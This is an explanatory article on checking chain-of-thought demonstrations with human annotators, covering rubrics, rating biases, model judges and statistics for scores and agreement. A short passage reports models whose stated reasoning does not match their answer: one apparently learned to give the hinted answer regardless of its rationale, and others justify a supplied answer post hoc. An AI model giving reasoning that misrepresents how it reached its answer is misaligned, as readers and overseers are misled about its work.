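# Checking chain-of-thought demonstrations with human annotators: what the scores show about prompts and about models

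## Chain-of-thought demonstrations and why people check them

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get better answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The user gives the model one or more solved problems, with the working written out, and then poses a new problem. Researchers at Google introduced the technique in 2022 for arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic puzzles, and others have since applied it to multimodal models, which take images as well as text. A model can do worse with the solved problems than without them. When that happens, researchers sometimes ask people to read and score the examples to find out whether they were the cause.

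### Prompts and demonstrations

A language model computes which words are likely to come next in a text, and it produces an answer by adding words one after another. The text it starts from is the prompt. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines a prompt as an input that guides the output of a generative model, and it counts photographs and recordings as well as text. Most prompts contain an instruction or a question, but some contain neither. One of the survey's examples gives the English word "Night" and its Spanish translation, then ends with the word "Morning". The natural continuation is the Spanish for "morning".

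The pair "Night: Noche" in that prompt is a demonstration, an example of the task already done. Researchers also call it an "exemplar" or a "shot". The item the model must respond to, here "Morning", is the query. Prompting with a handful of demonstrations is called few-shot prompting, or 4-shot or 8-shot when the number matters. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, only the query and perhaps an instruction.

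Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, but demonstrations in a prompt leave the weights unchanged. Their effect is still usually called "in-context learning". Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learn" misleading because the model may have had the skill since training, and the examples may only specify which task is wanted. This matters when judging a demonstration, because an example that supplies a method can go wrong in different ways from one that only signals a task.

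### What a rationale adds

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added reasoning to the demonstrations in the prompt. Others had already trained models on written-out solutions, but that requires a large and expensive collection. Wei and colleagues found that eight written-out solutions in the prompt could be enough. Their opening example is about a man who buys cans of tennis balls, and the example below has the same structure.

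| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | A baker has 4 rolls. She bakes 3 trays with 6 rolls on each. How many rolls does she have now? |
| Rationale | The baker starts with 4 rolls. 3 trays of 6 rolls make 18 rolls. 4 + 18 = 22. |
| Answer | The answer is 22. |
| Query, after the demonstration | A shelf holds 30 books. Readers borrow 12 and bring back 5. How many books are on the shelf? |

The first three rows make up the demonstration. Without the rationale, it would be an ordinary few-shot demonstration of the older kind. In Wei and colleagues' tennis-ball example, a model shown only the answer goes on to answer 27 to the next problem, about a cafeteria's apples, which is wrong. When the demonstration includes the rationale, the model writes out its own steps and correctly arrives at 9. The demonstration contains no information about apples, but it gives the model a pattern to continue in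 which the working comes before the answer.

When Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer in the demonstrations, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. They also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, to test whether the extra length alone raised accuracy, and again found almost no gain. Reasoning before the answer helped only very large models, with around 100 billion parameters (weights). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did with demonstrations that had no reasoning.

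A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that a model could produce such steps without demonstrations. They added "Let's think step by step" after the query, then asked for the final answer in a second prompt. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on two collections of arithmetic word problems.

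| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Query, no demonstrations | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| 8 demonstrations without rationales | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Query with "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| 8 demonstrations with rationales | 93.0 | 48.7 |

A researcher who had tried only the first prompt might have wrongly concluded that this model could not do multi-step arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had already inferred from their own results that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

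These founding results describe the models of 2022. Many current models reason step by step without being shown how, because their developers train them to. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for software developers, says the company's reasoning models generate an internal chain of thought. An older companion guide, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, advises against telling such models to think step by step, because this is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder them. It also recommends trying a prompt without demonstrations first.

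Experiments on openly available models have had similar results. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave recent models mathematics problems with and without demonstrations, telling them in both cases to reason step by step. For the stronger models, such as the larger members of the Qwen2.5 family, demonstrations brought no real gain in reasoning and mainly set the format of the answer. Rationales taken from more advanced models worked better than traditional ones but seldom beat the prompt without demonstrations. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still benefited from demonstrations. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, found strong benefits from chain of thought mainly in mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. Researchers therefore have less reason than in 2022 to expect demonstrations with rationales to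 raise accuracy.

### Where demonstrations come from

Wei and colleagues wrote their demonstrations by hand. They used a single set of eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests and did not tune it. To see how much the writer mattered, two other members of the team independently wrote rationales for the same questions. Accuracy on the arithmetic tests varied from writer to writer, but every version beat demonstrations without rationales by a wide margin. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* that the choice of writer changed accuracy by up to 28.2 percentage points on one symbolic task.

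People also make plain mistakes when writing demonstrations. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had to correct a wrong answer when they reused ten of the hand-written common-sense demonstrations in *STaR*. A person can read through ten examples one by one, but each new kind of task needs its own set, and a benchmark that matches every query with its own similar examples needs thousands.

Having a model write the demonstrations takes less human effort. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3 questions together with Kojima's sentence and used the output as demonstrations. The model got 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions wrong, or 21.3%. In one question, a chef has to cook 13 potatoes, has already cooked 5, and needs 6 minutes for each. The task is to find how long the rest will take. The model correctly calculates that the remaining 8 potatoes need 48 minutes, but then adds the 30 minutes already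 spent and answers 78. In another question, it correctly calculates that seven adult meals at $5 each cost $35, but then adds the number of children, who eat free, and answers $43. The model tended to repeat such errors when a new question resembled the faulty demonstrations.

If the right answers are on file, a program can catch both of these, but it cannot catch a poor rationale that happens to end correctly. Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales with which a Google model, LaMDA, had reached right answers on GSM8K, and found two that were right by coincidence. Such luck is rare when the answer can be any number but common in multiple choice. Zelikman and colleagues note that with five options, a model will be right about 20% of the time whatever the quality of its reasoning. In one example from their paper, the question is what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has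 run home. The rationale given is that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is "tree". The answer is correct and the premise is true, but the premise is irrelevant to the answer.

Some rationales come from a model that was given the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues produce these with a procedure they call rationalization. The model first tries a question unaided. If it fails, the researchers mark the correct option in the prompt as a hint and ask for a rationale again. They then delete the hint and keep the rationale as though the model had produced it alone. The model ordinarily draws a rationale *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*), where *x* is the question. With the hint, it draws from *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*), where *y* is the right answer. The second distribution can yield usable rationales for questions the model cannot yet solve. Zelikman and colleagues wanted these rationales as training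 data, but the procedure also works for prompts.

Giving the model the correct answer first removes most wrong answers but introduces another fault, reasoning fitted to that answer. *STaR* includes a question about where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model's rationale is that people wait for flights at an airport, but its answer is "train station", which matches the answer key. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this to training that included hints, from which the model had apparently learned that the final answer always matched the hint, regardless of the rationale.

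The break in that example is easy to see, but other cases may be much harder to spot. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model that has the answer in its input tends to justify it instead of deriving it, and this need not make the text read worse or the final answer less accurate. When Peng and colleagues instructed the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the rationale, but the answer had more influence on the choice of each next word. They worry about models trained on such text, which later have to reason without being given the answer. They did not test demonstrations in prompts. A query in a prompt also comes without its answer, but whether the same harm follows is an open question.

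In practice researchers combine these methods. In *FewMMBench*, a benchmark for multimodal models, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) had one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, write an answer and an explanation for each demonstration. When the answer was wrong or the explanation incomplete, they inserted the correct label and had the model write the explanation again. The collection can therefore have both weaknesses: rationales fitted to a supplied answer, and rationales that passed because of a lucky guess. Lucky guesses are a real possibility because the questions offer only two to four options.

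### Why researchers have people check them

A program can quickly compare a final answer with a label, but deciding whether the steps before it are true, relevant and sufficient takes judgement, so researchers ask human annotators to do it. The annotators usually review a sample. They mark each final answer as right or wrong and rate the rationale, often on a scale from 1 to 5.

People check demonstrations partly for quality control, since anyone who publishes thousands of machine-written examples will want to know how many are bad. The ratings can also help diagnose why a model's accuracy falls when demonstrations with rationales are added to its prompt. If the demonstrations contain wrong answers or muddled steps, the model may simply be continuing a bad pattern, and its low score is weak evidence of how it would do with better ones. High ratings from annotators are supposed to rule this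 out. Dogan and colleagues reported lower accuracy when prompts included demonstrations with rationales and, because the ratings were good, attributed the drop to the models rather than the prompts.

When a model does badly with demonstrations that people have rated highly, the ratings might show that the fault lies with the model, or they might show only that the examples read well to a person. If they show only that, the remaining question is what else a researcher would have to establish before concluding that the model is at fault.

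## How annotators judge correctness and reasoning quality

The meaning of a high rating depends on what the annotators had to judge. A rationale that is easy to follow but contains a false step will score well if annotators rate only its clarity. Researchers wrote most of the rubrics (scoring guides) discussed here for reasoning that models produce when they answer questions, but the rubrics can also be used for demonstrations, which have the same parts.

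### A rating task from start to finish

Annotators usually begin with instructions that define what they are to score. In *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three researchers label 100 rationales on eight qualities, six of them with a yes or no. The instructions gave four labelled examples for each quality. One example for "logicality", which means that the reasoning is enough to reach the answer, asks who married the composer of a certain song. The rationale describes Harry Ruby as an American composer and says that he married the actress Eileen Percy, which is the right answer. The correct label is still "no", because the rationale never says that Ruby composed the song. Readers easily supply such a link without noticing that it is missing, and annotators learn from the example to look for it.

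The annotator then sees the item, which for a demonstration includes the question, any image or answer options, the rationale and the final answer. The researchers must also decide whether to show the reference answer from the dataset's answer key. The order of the annotation questions matters too, because an annotator who has just marked the final answer as right will judge the rationale knowing that it led to the right answer.

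A scale from 1 to 5 needs anchors, which are short descriptions of what each score means, because without them annotators can give different scores to work they judge to be equally good. *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides an anchor for every point on its scale for overall quality. A 5 means clear, correct and fully justified, a 3 means partly correct with notable gaps or minor errors, and a 1 means incomprehensible and completely incorrect.

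Finally, researchers combine the verdicts into one score. Lee and colleagues kept the label that most of their three annotators chose. A majority vote can correct individual slips, but it reinforces mistakes that most annotators are inclined to make. Suppose three people work independently and each has a 60% chance of noticing a false step. The chance that at least two notice it is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, slightly better than one person alone. If each has only a 40% chance, the chance that at least two notice it is 0.352, which is worse than one person alone.

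Averaging scores can hide information. Wan and colleagues had annotators score coherency and overall quality separately, then averaged the two. A rationale that is perfectly coherent but mostly incorrect could get 5 for coherency and 2 for quality, which gives the same mean (3.5) as the 4 and 3 that a mostly coherent, partly correct rationale could get.

### Right answers and good reasoning

If a dataset has no answer key, annotators have to solve each problem themselves before they can judge the final answer. Their verdict on the answer often differs from their verdict on the reasoning.

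*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. The model first calculates the factor as 4 and gets 15. It then expresses doubt about this, finds 12 by another method, writes that it is confused, and repeats the calculation twice more before answering 23. That answer is correct, but the response scored only 2 out of 5 on each of four qualities.

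Correct answers may often come with flawed rationales. Of Lee and colleagues' 100 rationales, 78 accompanied a correct answer, but only 40 passed all three yes-or-no questions about logicality, consistency and redundancy. At least 38 therefore accompanied a correct answer but failed at least one question. Some of these may have failed only for redundancy, which is a much smaller fault than a false step.

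A rationale can also contain valid reasoning but give the wrong answer. It may correctly work out that a baker has 22 rolls, then give the letter of the option that says 20. The reasoning deserves full marks and the answer none. Or the writer may misread a number in the question and reason correctly from it. The inferences are then valid but the starting point is false, so the score depends on whether annotators are rating the logic or the truth of the steps.

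Some rubrics combine correctness and reasoning quality in one score. Wan and colleagues' scale for overall quality gives the top score only to responses that are both clear and correct, and the bottom score to those that are neither. No score description clearly fits a well-argued rationale with a wrong answer, or a muddled one with a right answer, so annotators have to decide which matters more. Scoring correctness and reasoning quality separately avoids this problem.

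### What different rubrics pick up

A single overall score is quick to give, and annotators can take any fault into account. But the score does not reveal which fault lowered it. For that reason many researchers ask for several scores. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *LogiCoT*, drew 200 reasoning chains at random from about 69,000 that GPT-4 had written as training data. Three annotators rated them from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

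| Quality | Question for the annotator | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the chain relate directly to the question? | 4.9 |
| Coherence | Is it logically consistent? | 4.7 |
| Completeness | Does it explain the reasoning fully? | 4.5 |
| Faithfulness | Is it factual, with no invented details? | 4.5 |

The overall mean would be 4.65, which doesn't show that the chains stayed on topic better than they stuck to the facts. The four questions don't cover whether the final answer is right or whether the chain contains needless steps.

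Scores with the same name are comparable across studies only if the studies define the term in the same way. Liu and colleagues call a chain coherent if it is logically consistent, Wan and colleagues if it makes sense regardless of whether it is correct, and Lee and colleagues if it has no redundant information. Definitions of "faithfulness" also differ. Liu and colleagues use it to mean factual accuracy, while Pathak and colleagues use it to mean internal consistency without hidden shortcuts.

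Extra scores do not always add information. Pathak and colleagues had a model score the responses of nine other models on six benchmarks, using four scales: faithfulness, coherence, utility (whether each step helps and its calculations are right) and factuality. The first three scales were strongly correlated with one another (0.90 to 0.98), while factuality was much more independent (0.35 to 0.61), so two well-chosen scales might have given nearly the same information as four. In one response, the model solved the problem and then kept repeating itself. The response scored 5 for factuality, because everything in it was true to the problem, and 2 on the other three scales.

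All these annotators score the chain as a whole. In step-level rating, the annotator judges each step separately, which makes it possible to say where a chain goes wrong. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, split each chain into steps and had five expert annotators rate both the steps and the whole. They used nine types of error:

- faulty grammar
- facts that do not match the question
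- invented information
- redundant information
- repetition of an earlier step
- a missing step
- steps that contradict each other or do not hang together
- missing common-sense knowledge
- wrong arithmetic

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) uses a shorter list of criteria. Eight annotators judged whether each step was relevant, mathematically accurate, consistent with earlier steps and correct overall. A sample problem shows why judging each step can be useful. Tickets cost $40, and Mr. Benson buys 12 with a 5% discount on every ticket after the tenth. The solution first works out what another customer paid, which is irrelevant. It correctly finds a discount of $2 per ticket, then gives it as $0.02. It subtracts two discounts of $2 from $480 and wrongly gets $478, but the last line gives the correct total, $476. A step-level annotator would record three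 different faults and where they occur, which a single overall score, perhaps a 2 or a 3, would not show.

Fewer than 2% of the errors that those eight annotators marked fell outside relevance, mathematics and consistency, so these three categories cover faults in the written steps well. But an annotator who checks one step at a time may overlook a missing step, such as the one in the Harry Ruby example. This is a reason to rate the whole chain as well, as Golovneva and colleagues did, or to ask about completeness, as Liu and colleagues did.

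### One rationale, scored both ways

Consider a made-up demonstration. A museum ticket costs $12 and children pay half. Two adults and three children have $50. Is that enough?

| Step | Rationale | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two adult tickets cost 2 × 12 = $24. | True |
| 2 | A child pays half of $12, which is $6. | True |
| 3 | Three children's tickets cost 3 × 6 = $21. | False: they cost $18 |
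| 4 | Together the tickets cost 24 + 21 = $45. | Adds up, but the true total is $42 |
| 5 | $45 is less than $50, so the answer is yes. | Right answer |

The correctness score is perfect. With only two possible answers, a small mistake often makes no difference to the result.

Under Wan and colleagues' whole-chain rubric, an annotator who notices the error would probably give 3 or 4 for overall quality and 5 for coherency, a mean of 4 or 4.5. An annotator who misses it would give 5 for both. On Liu and colleagues' four scales, the error might lower only the faithfulness score, by one point, for a mean of 4.75. In either case, a rationale with a plain arithmetic mistake gets a score most readers would take as a sign of high quality.

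An annotator labeling each step marks step 3 as an arithmetic error. Step 4 is harder to classify because its addition is correct but one of the numbers it adds is wrong. It passes if annotators judge only the calculation, but fails if they judge the whole step. The instructions must specify which to judge, or annotators who agree about the facts will give different labels.

Researchers who want a single number from step-level labels must also choose how to combine them. Suppose two of three annotators notice the mistake, so that step 3 gets 1/3 for mathematical accuracy and the other four steps get 1. The ordinary mean is 0.87. The lowest step score, which treats a chain as no better than its worst step, is 0.33. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* uses the geometric mean to combine step scores from a model, as a milder alternative to taking the lowest. For five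 steps this is the fifth root of the product of the scores:

(1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.80

If all three annotators had noticed the mistake, the ordinary mean would be 0.80, and the lowest score and the geometric mean would both be 0. Readers therefore need to know which of these rules produced a reported score.

### What distorts the ratings

Knowing the answer makes a rationale look better or worse than it is. People tend to accept a weak argument when they already believe its conclusion and to find fault with a sound one when they don't, a tendency psychologists call "belief bias". In the museum example, an annotator who knows that the answer is yes has less reason to recalculate 3 × 6. Pathak and colleagues showed their ten annotators the reference answer along with the question and the response. This makes wrong results easier to spot, but also exposes the ratings of the reasoning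 to belief bias.

Fluent or confident wording can have a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive a model's text was and found that this changed how many factual errors annotators perceived in it. Good prose is also weak evidence of good reasoning. Of Lee and colleagues' 100 rationales, 80 passed all three questions about fluency, naturalness and readability. Only 40 passed the three about reasoning, so at least 40 read well but had a fault of logic, consistency or redundancy. Fluency and naturalness also differed little between rationales with right and wrong answers.

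Annotators can spot some errors only if they have the relevant knowledge. In an example from Golovneva and colleagues, Shelley is visiting the city with the famous market where they throw the fish, and the question is whether she is likely to be near the Pacific Ocean. GPT-3 answers no, on the grounds that a city with a famous market could be anywhere in the world. This answer would seem reasonably cautious to someone who has never heard of Seattle's Pike Place Market. Golovneva and colleagues chose experts over crowd workers because they considered the task mentally demanding and thought it required fine distinctions. Wan and colleagues' ten annotators all had technical degrees, which suit arithmetic but don't guarantee the knowledge needed for a question like the one about Shelley.

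Even capable annotators may disagree about what good reasoning looks like. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* reports that agreement between annotators varied widely, and suggests this is because people reason in different styles. The researchers had already seen the problem in a pilot study and clarified the guidelines, but it persisted.

Images add another source of error. Suppose the museum question came with a photograph of a price list, and the rationale misread $12 as $10. The tickets would then come to 20 + 15 = $35, every step would follow from the one before, and the answer would still be yes. An annotator could find the mistake only by looking at the photograph. *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose long reasoning drifts away from the image and ends in fluent conclusions that the image does not support. Annotators compared reasoning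 from three versions of a model and ranked the paper's own version first for its use of the image in 62.1% of cases, against 23.7% and 14.2% for the other two. The three were much closer on coherence, at 40.5%, 30.1% and 29.4%, so annotators who rated only coherence would have missed most of the difference.

Judging correctness and reasoning quality is tiring. Each of Kang and colleagues' ten annotators worked through 100 items, each with an image and three chains of reasoning. Every item required two rankings and three ratings, so each person gave 500 verdicts. Late in such a series, annotators may be tempted to skim the text and give their usual score. Rating individual steps adds more work, because a five-step rationale needs five sets of labels. Researchers can test for fatigue by giving annotators the same item early and late and comparing the scores.

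### Safeguards

Kang and colleagues took several precautions against these distortions, including hiding the reference answer so that annotators could not use it to infer whether the reasoning was faithful to the image. However, an annotator who can solve the problem will still recognise a right answer at the end of a rationale. A researcher could go further by collecting the reasoning score before revealing any final answer, and the correctness score afterwards, when knowing the reference answer helps.

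They also removed the models' names and shuffled the three chains separately for each annotator, so that neither a model's reputation nor its position on the screen could affect its ranking. Annotators had to rank the chains independently on use of the image and on coherence. The two sets of rankings were very different, which suggests that annotators did this, because a single overall impression would have produced similar rankings on both.

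Before the main task, candidates passed a screening exam and rated five calibration items. Two authors and two outside reviewers had already ranked these items, and only candidates who came close enough to their rankings could continue. During the task, the researchers spot-checked 10% of the submissions for consistency. Five items are enough to find people who have misunderstood the instructions, but too few to cover the many ways a rationale can fail. Calibration also pulls annotators towards the researchers' own view of good reasoning, so the ratings will share any blind spots in that view.

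To check demonstrations, this design would need scores with fixed anchors instead of rankings. A ranking establishes which of three chains is best, but all three may be bad, so it can't establish whether a demonstration is good enough to use.

### Model judges

Careful rating is slow, so researchers increasingly give a language model the question, the rationale and the rubric, and have it assign the scores. Pathak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score 13,500 responses for about $12. At that price, a researcher can check every demonstration in a benchmark instead of a sample.

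The model judge then needs to be checked against people. Pathak and colleagues had ten people score 500 responses without seeing the model's scores. The model came within one point of the human score 78% of the time, but two raters choosing numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be that close 52% of the time. The correlation of 0.73 is better evidence of agreement, because it shows that the model and the people put the responses in broadly the same order. Each response had only one human rater, however, so a disagreement could be the person's mistake as easily as the model's. Kang and colleagues used three model judges, which matched the majority of their human annotators on 72% of items.

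Weaker models have done worse. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, judgments of relevance and consistency by Falcon-40B, an open model from 2023, correlated only slightly with human opinion. In puzzles about whether a coin ends up heads, it gave lower relevance scores to steps in which nobody flips the coin, although the solver has to track those too. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to how well a current judge would do.

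How well an automatic scorer performs also depends on how researchers test it. Golovneva and colleagues developed scorers based mostly on how similar pieces of text are in meaning. They tested these scorers first on correct solutions into which they had inserted errors, and then on chains in which experts had found real errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best results ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 on the six datasets with inserted errors, but only from 0.54 to 0.82 on the five with real errors. A scorer that detects every inserted error may therefore still miss many real ones.

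Agreement with people is also limited evidence that a model judge is accurate, because people and models can share a bias. In Pathak and colleagues' study, both the model and the human annotators saw the reference answer. If seeing it made both more lenient towards reasoning that ended correctly, they would agree and both be wrong. Pathak and colleagues also warn that a model judge may prefer reasoning that is easier for it to read. If fluent wording also sways human annotators, adding a model judge will not correct the error.

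## What means, score distributions and agreement figures show

Dogan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy they found to the models because "demonstration quality is generally high". Three annotators had rated 450 demonstrations from *FewMMBench*, 50 for each of its nine tasks. The majority judged the final answer correct in 82.2% of cases. The mean score for reasoning was 4.01 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.05, and 66.2% scored 4 or higher. Agreement was 0.60 for correctness and 0.49 for reasoning quality, on scales where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

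These figures are good evidence that most of the demonstrations were decent. Whether they show that the prompts were not at fault depends more on the remaining demonstrations and on how trustworthy the scores are.

### Two ways to average 4

If every demonstration in a collection is decent and scores 4, the mean is 4.0. If 75% score 5 and the other 25% are worthless and score 1, the mean is also 4.0 (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1). The standard deviation distinguishes the two collections, since it is 0 for the first and 1.73 for the second. *FewMMBench* has a standard deviation of 1.05, which is between the two.

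A third of its sample (33.8%, or 152 demonstrations) scored below 4. Dogan and colleagues plot the full distribution, but their summary figures alone reveal a good deal about this group. Let *L* be its mean score and *U* the mean score of the rest. Then:

0.338*L* + 0.662*U* = 4.01

The variance of all the scores is 1.05², or 1.10. The gap between the groups contributes 0.338 × 0.662 × (*U* − *L*)² of this. That contribution cannot exceed 1.10, so the gap is at most 2.2 points, and *L* is at least 2.5. *L* also cannot be much above 3.0, because the scores would then be too close together to produce a standard deviation of 1.05. The lower third therefore averaged between about 2.5 and 3.0, which is mediocre, though some of these demonstrations may have just missed a 4.

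This lower tail matters more than the mean because Dogan and colleagues want to rule out faulty demonstrations as the cause of the drop in accuracy, so they need to know how many are faulty and how badly. Improving half of the demonstrations from 4 to 5 would raise the mean by half a point without fixing any of the faulty ones. A model also reads four or eight demonstrations together, and an excellent one does not correct a false step in another.

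Fewer demonstrations pass both checks than either headline figure may suggest. The majority did not accept the final answer in 80 demonstrations, and 152 scored below 4 for reasoning. The number that pass both checks is therefore between 218 (48%), if the two groups do not overlap, and 298 (66%), if all 80 are among the 152. It is probably nearer 298, since a wrong answer tends to lower the reasoning score too.

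Each demonstration's score is itself the mean of three annotators' ratings. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 average 3.67, and so do ratings of 4, 4 and 3. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 average exactly 4, so the demonstration counts as good even though one annotator found a serious fault. That annotator may have been the only one to check the rationale against the picture. Researchers could reveal such cases by also reporting how many demonstrations received a 1 or a 2 from at least one annotator.

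### From 450 ratings to the whole collection

The 450 demonstrations are a sample, and another sample would have produced slightly different figures. For a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* items, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.822 and *n* = 450, the margin is 3.5 percentage points. The intervals below for proportions use the Wilson method, which is more accurate than this formula when proportions are near 0 or 1.

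| Measure | In the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer judged correct | 82.2% (370 of 450) | 78.4% to 85.5% |
| Reasoning score below 4 | 33.8% (152 of 450) | 29.6% to 38.3% |
| Mean reasoning score | 4.01 | 3.91 to 4.11 |

A sample of 450 is large enough to describe the benchmark as a whole, but it is much less informative about single tasks. For a task with 50 demonstrations and the same proportion correct, the margin of error grows to 10.6 points either way, and two such tasks would have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. This is a limitation because accuracy may fall on some tasks because of the demonstrations and on others for different reasons.

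Taking equal samples from each task also does not reproduce the makeup of the collection, because the number of demonstrations varies widely between tasks. Dogan and colleagues give a breakdown that adds up to 11,753 demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations | Share of collection | Share of rated sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute recognition | 2,855 | 24.3% | 11.1% |
| Spatial relations | 2,122 | 18.1% | 11.1% |
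| Object counting | 2,060 | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| Object recognition | 1,362 | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| Temporal reasoning | 856 | 7.3% | 11.1% |
| Action recognition | 741 | 6.3% | 11.1% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 670 | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Coreference resolution | 558 | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| Plurality recognition | 529 | 4.5% | 11.1% |

If 60% of the attribute-recognition demonstrations and 85% of those for every other task had correct answers, the rated sample would show 82.2% correct, as it did, but the true figure for the collection would be 78.9%. That 3.3-point error is almost as large as the sampling margin of error, and rating more demonstrations in the same proportions would not reduce it. Multiplying each task's result by its share of the collection before adding the results up would correct it.

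Weighting by the size of each task still does not quite reflect what appears in the models' prompts. Plurality recognition has 250 queries with eight demonstrations each, but only 529 different demonstrations fill those 2,000 places, so each one appears in almost four prompts on average. For attribute recognition the average is 1.4. Weights based on use would therefore count a bad plurality demonstration more heavily.

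All these intervals also take the annotators' verdicts as correct. They cover the luck of the draw and nothing else.

### Are a 4 and a 5 as far apart as a 1 and a 2?

Ratings are ordinal, so a 5 is better than a 4, but nobody has measured by how much. Averaging them assumes that all steps on the scale are equal, which can change which of two collections looks better. If every demonstration in one collection scores 4, its mean is 4.0. If another has 60% 5s and 40% 3s, its mean is 4.2. But suppose a 5 is only slightly better than a 4 while a 3 is much worse, so that fairer values for 5, 4 and 3 would be 4.5, 4 and 2. The mean of the mixed collection then drops to 3.5, below the uniform collection's 4.0.

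Statisticians have argued about this for decades. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article that mentioned Likert scales (the usual name for such ratings) and analysed ordinal data treated the data as measured quantities. They showed that this can produce false differences, miss real ones, and reverse the order of two means. Averaging several ratings of each item, as Dogan and colleagues did, does not solve the problem.

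The alternative that they recommend is an ordered-probit model. It represents quality as a continuous quantity that nobody observes directly, divided by cut-points into the five scores. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation 1, the probability of score *i* is:

P(score = *i*) = Φ(τᵢ − *μ*) − Φ(τᵢ₋₁ − *μ*)

Here τᵢ is the cut-point above score *i*, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For example, if 33.8% of single ratings fell below 4, the cut-point between 3 and 4 would lie 0.42 standard deviations below average quality. The data determine the distances between cut-points, so those distances can differ.

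Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, estimated how often this choice makes experiments miss real differences between systems. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of machine-written text, then used these models to simulate experiments in which one system was better than another. The ordinal analysis detected the difference more often at every setting, and with 50 items it did about as well as the interval analysis with 100. The size of this advantage may not carry over to real ratings, because the simulated ratings came from the same kind of model that the ordinal analysis uses.

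Other researchers see little danger in using means. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* endorses a review by medical education researcher Geoff Norman, who used real and simulated data to argue that conventional tests work well with ordinal ratings. But *Robustness of statistical methods* warns that early studies of this question underestimated how far real data depart from the ideal. It also discusses ceiling effects, which distort the mean and variance when many scores are at the top of the scale. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) takes a middle position, recommending that researchers check whether an analysis's assumptions are plausible instead of banning certain analyses for certain kinds of scale.

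Most of this dispute concerns comparisons between groups. Dogan and colleagues use their mean to describe a single collection, and it is a rough but acceptable summary for that purpose. The objection becomes serious if someone uses small differences in mean rating to decide which tasks have better demonstrations. A table with the number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s would avoid the problem, since counting requires no assumption about the distances between ratings.

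### Agreement on whether the answer is right

Agreement figures describe how far annotators give the same item the same score. The simplest is the proportion of verdicts that match, but two people who both answer "true" most of the time will often match by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator, 1 − Pₑ, is the most agreement beyond chance that annotators could reach, and kappa is the fraction of it that they reached.

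Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more by counting pairs. If *n* annotators judge each item and nᵢⱼ of them put item *i* in category *j*, the share of pairs that agree on the item is:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

With three annotators, Pᵢ is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 1/3 for a two-to-one vote, and 0 if all three differ. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all items. Fleiss' method calculates chance agreement by squaring each category's share of all verdicts and adding the squares.

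Dogan and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60 for correctness. Their annotators could answer "true", "false" or "other". For a rough calculation, suppose that 82.2% of single verdicts were "true", the same as the majority figure, and the rest "false". Chance agreement is then:

Pₑ = 0.822² + 0.178² ≈ 0.71

Solving the kappa formula for observed agreement gives 0.71 + 0.60 × 0.29 ≈ 0.88, so any two annotators gave the same verdict on about 88% of the demonstrations. This looks much better than the kappa of 0.60.

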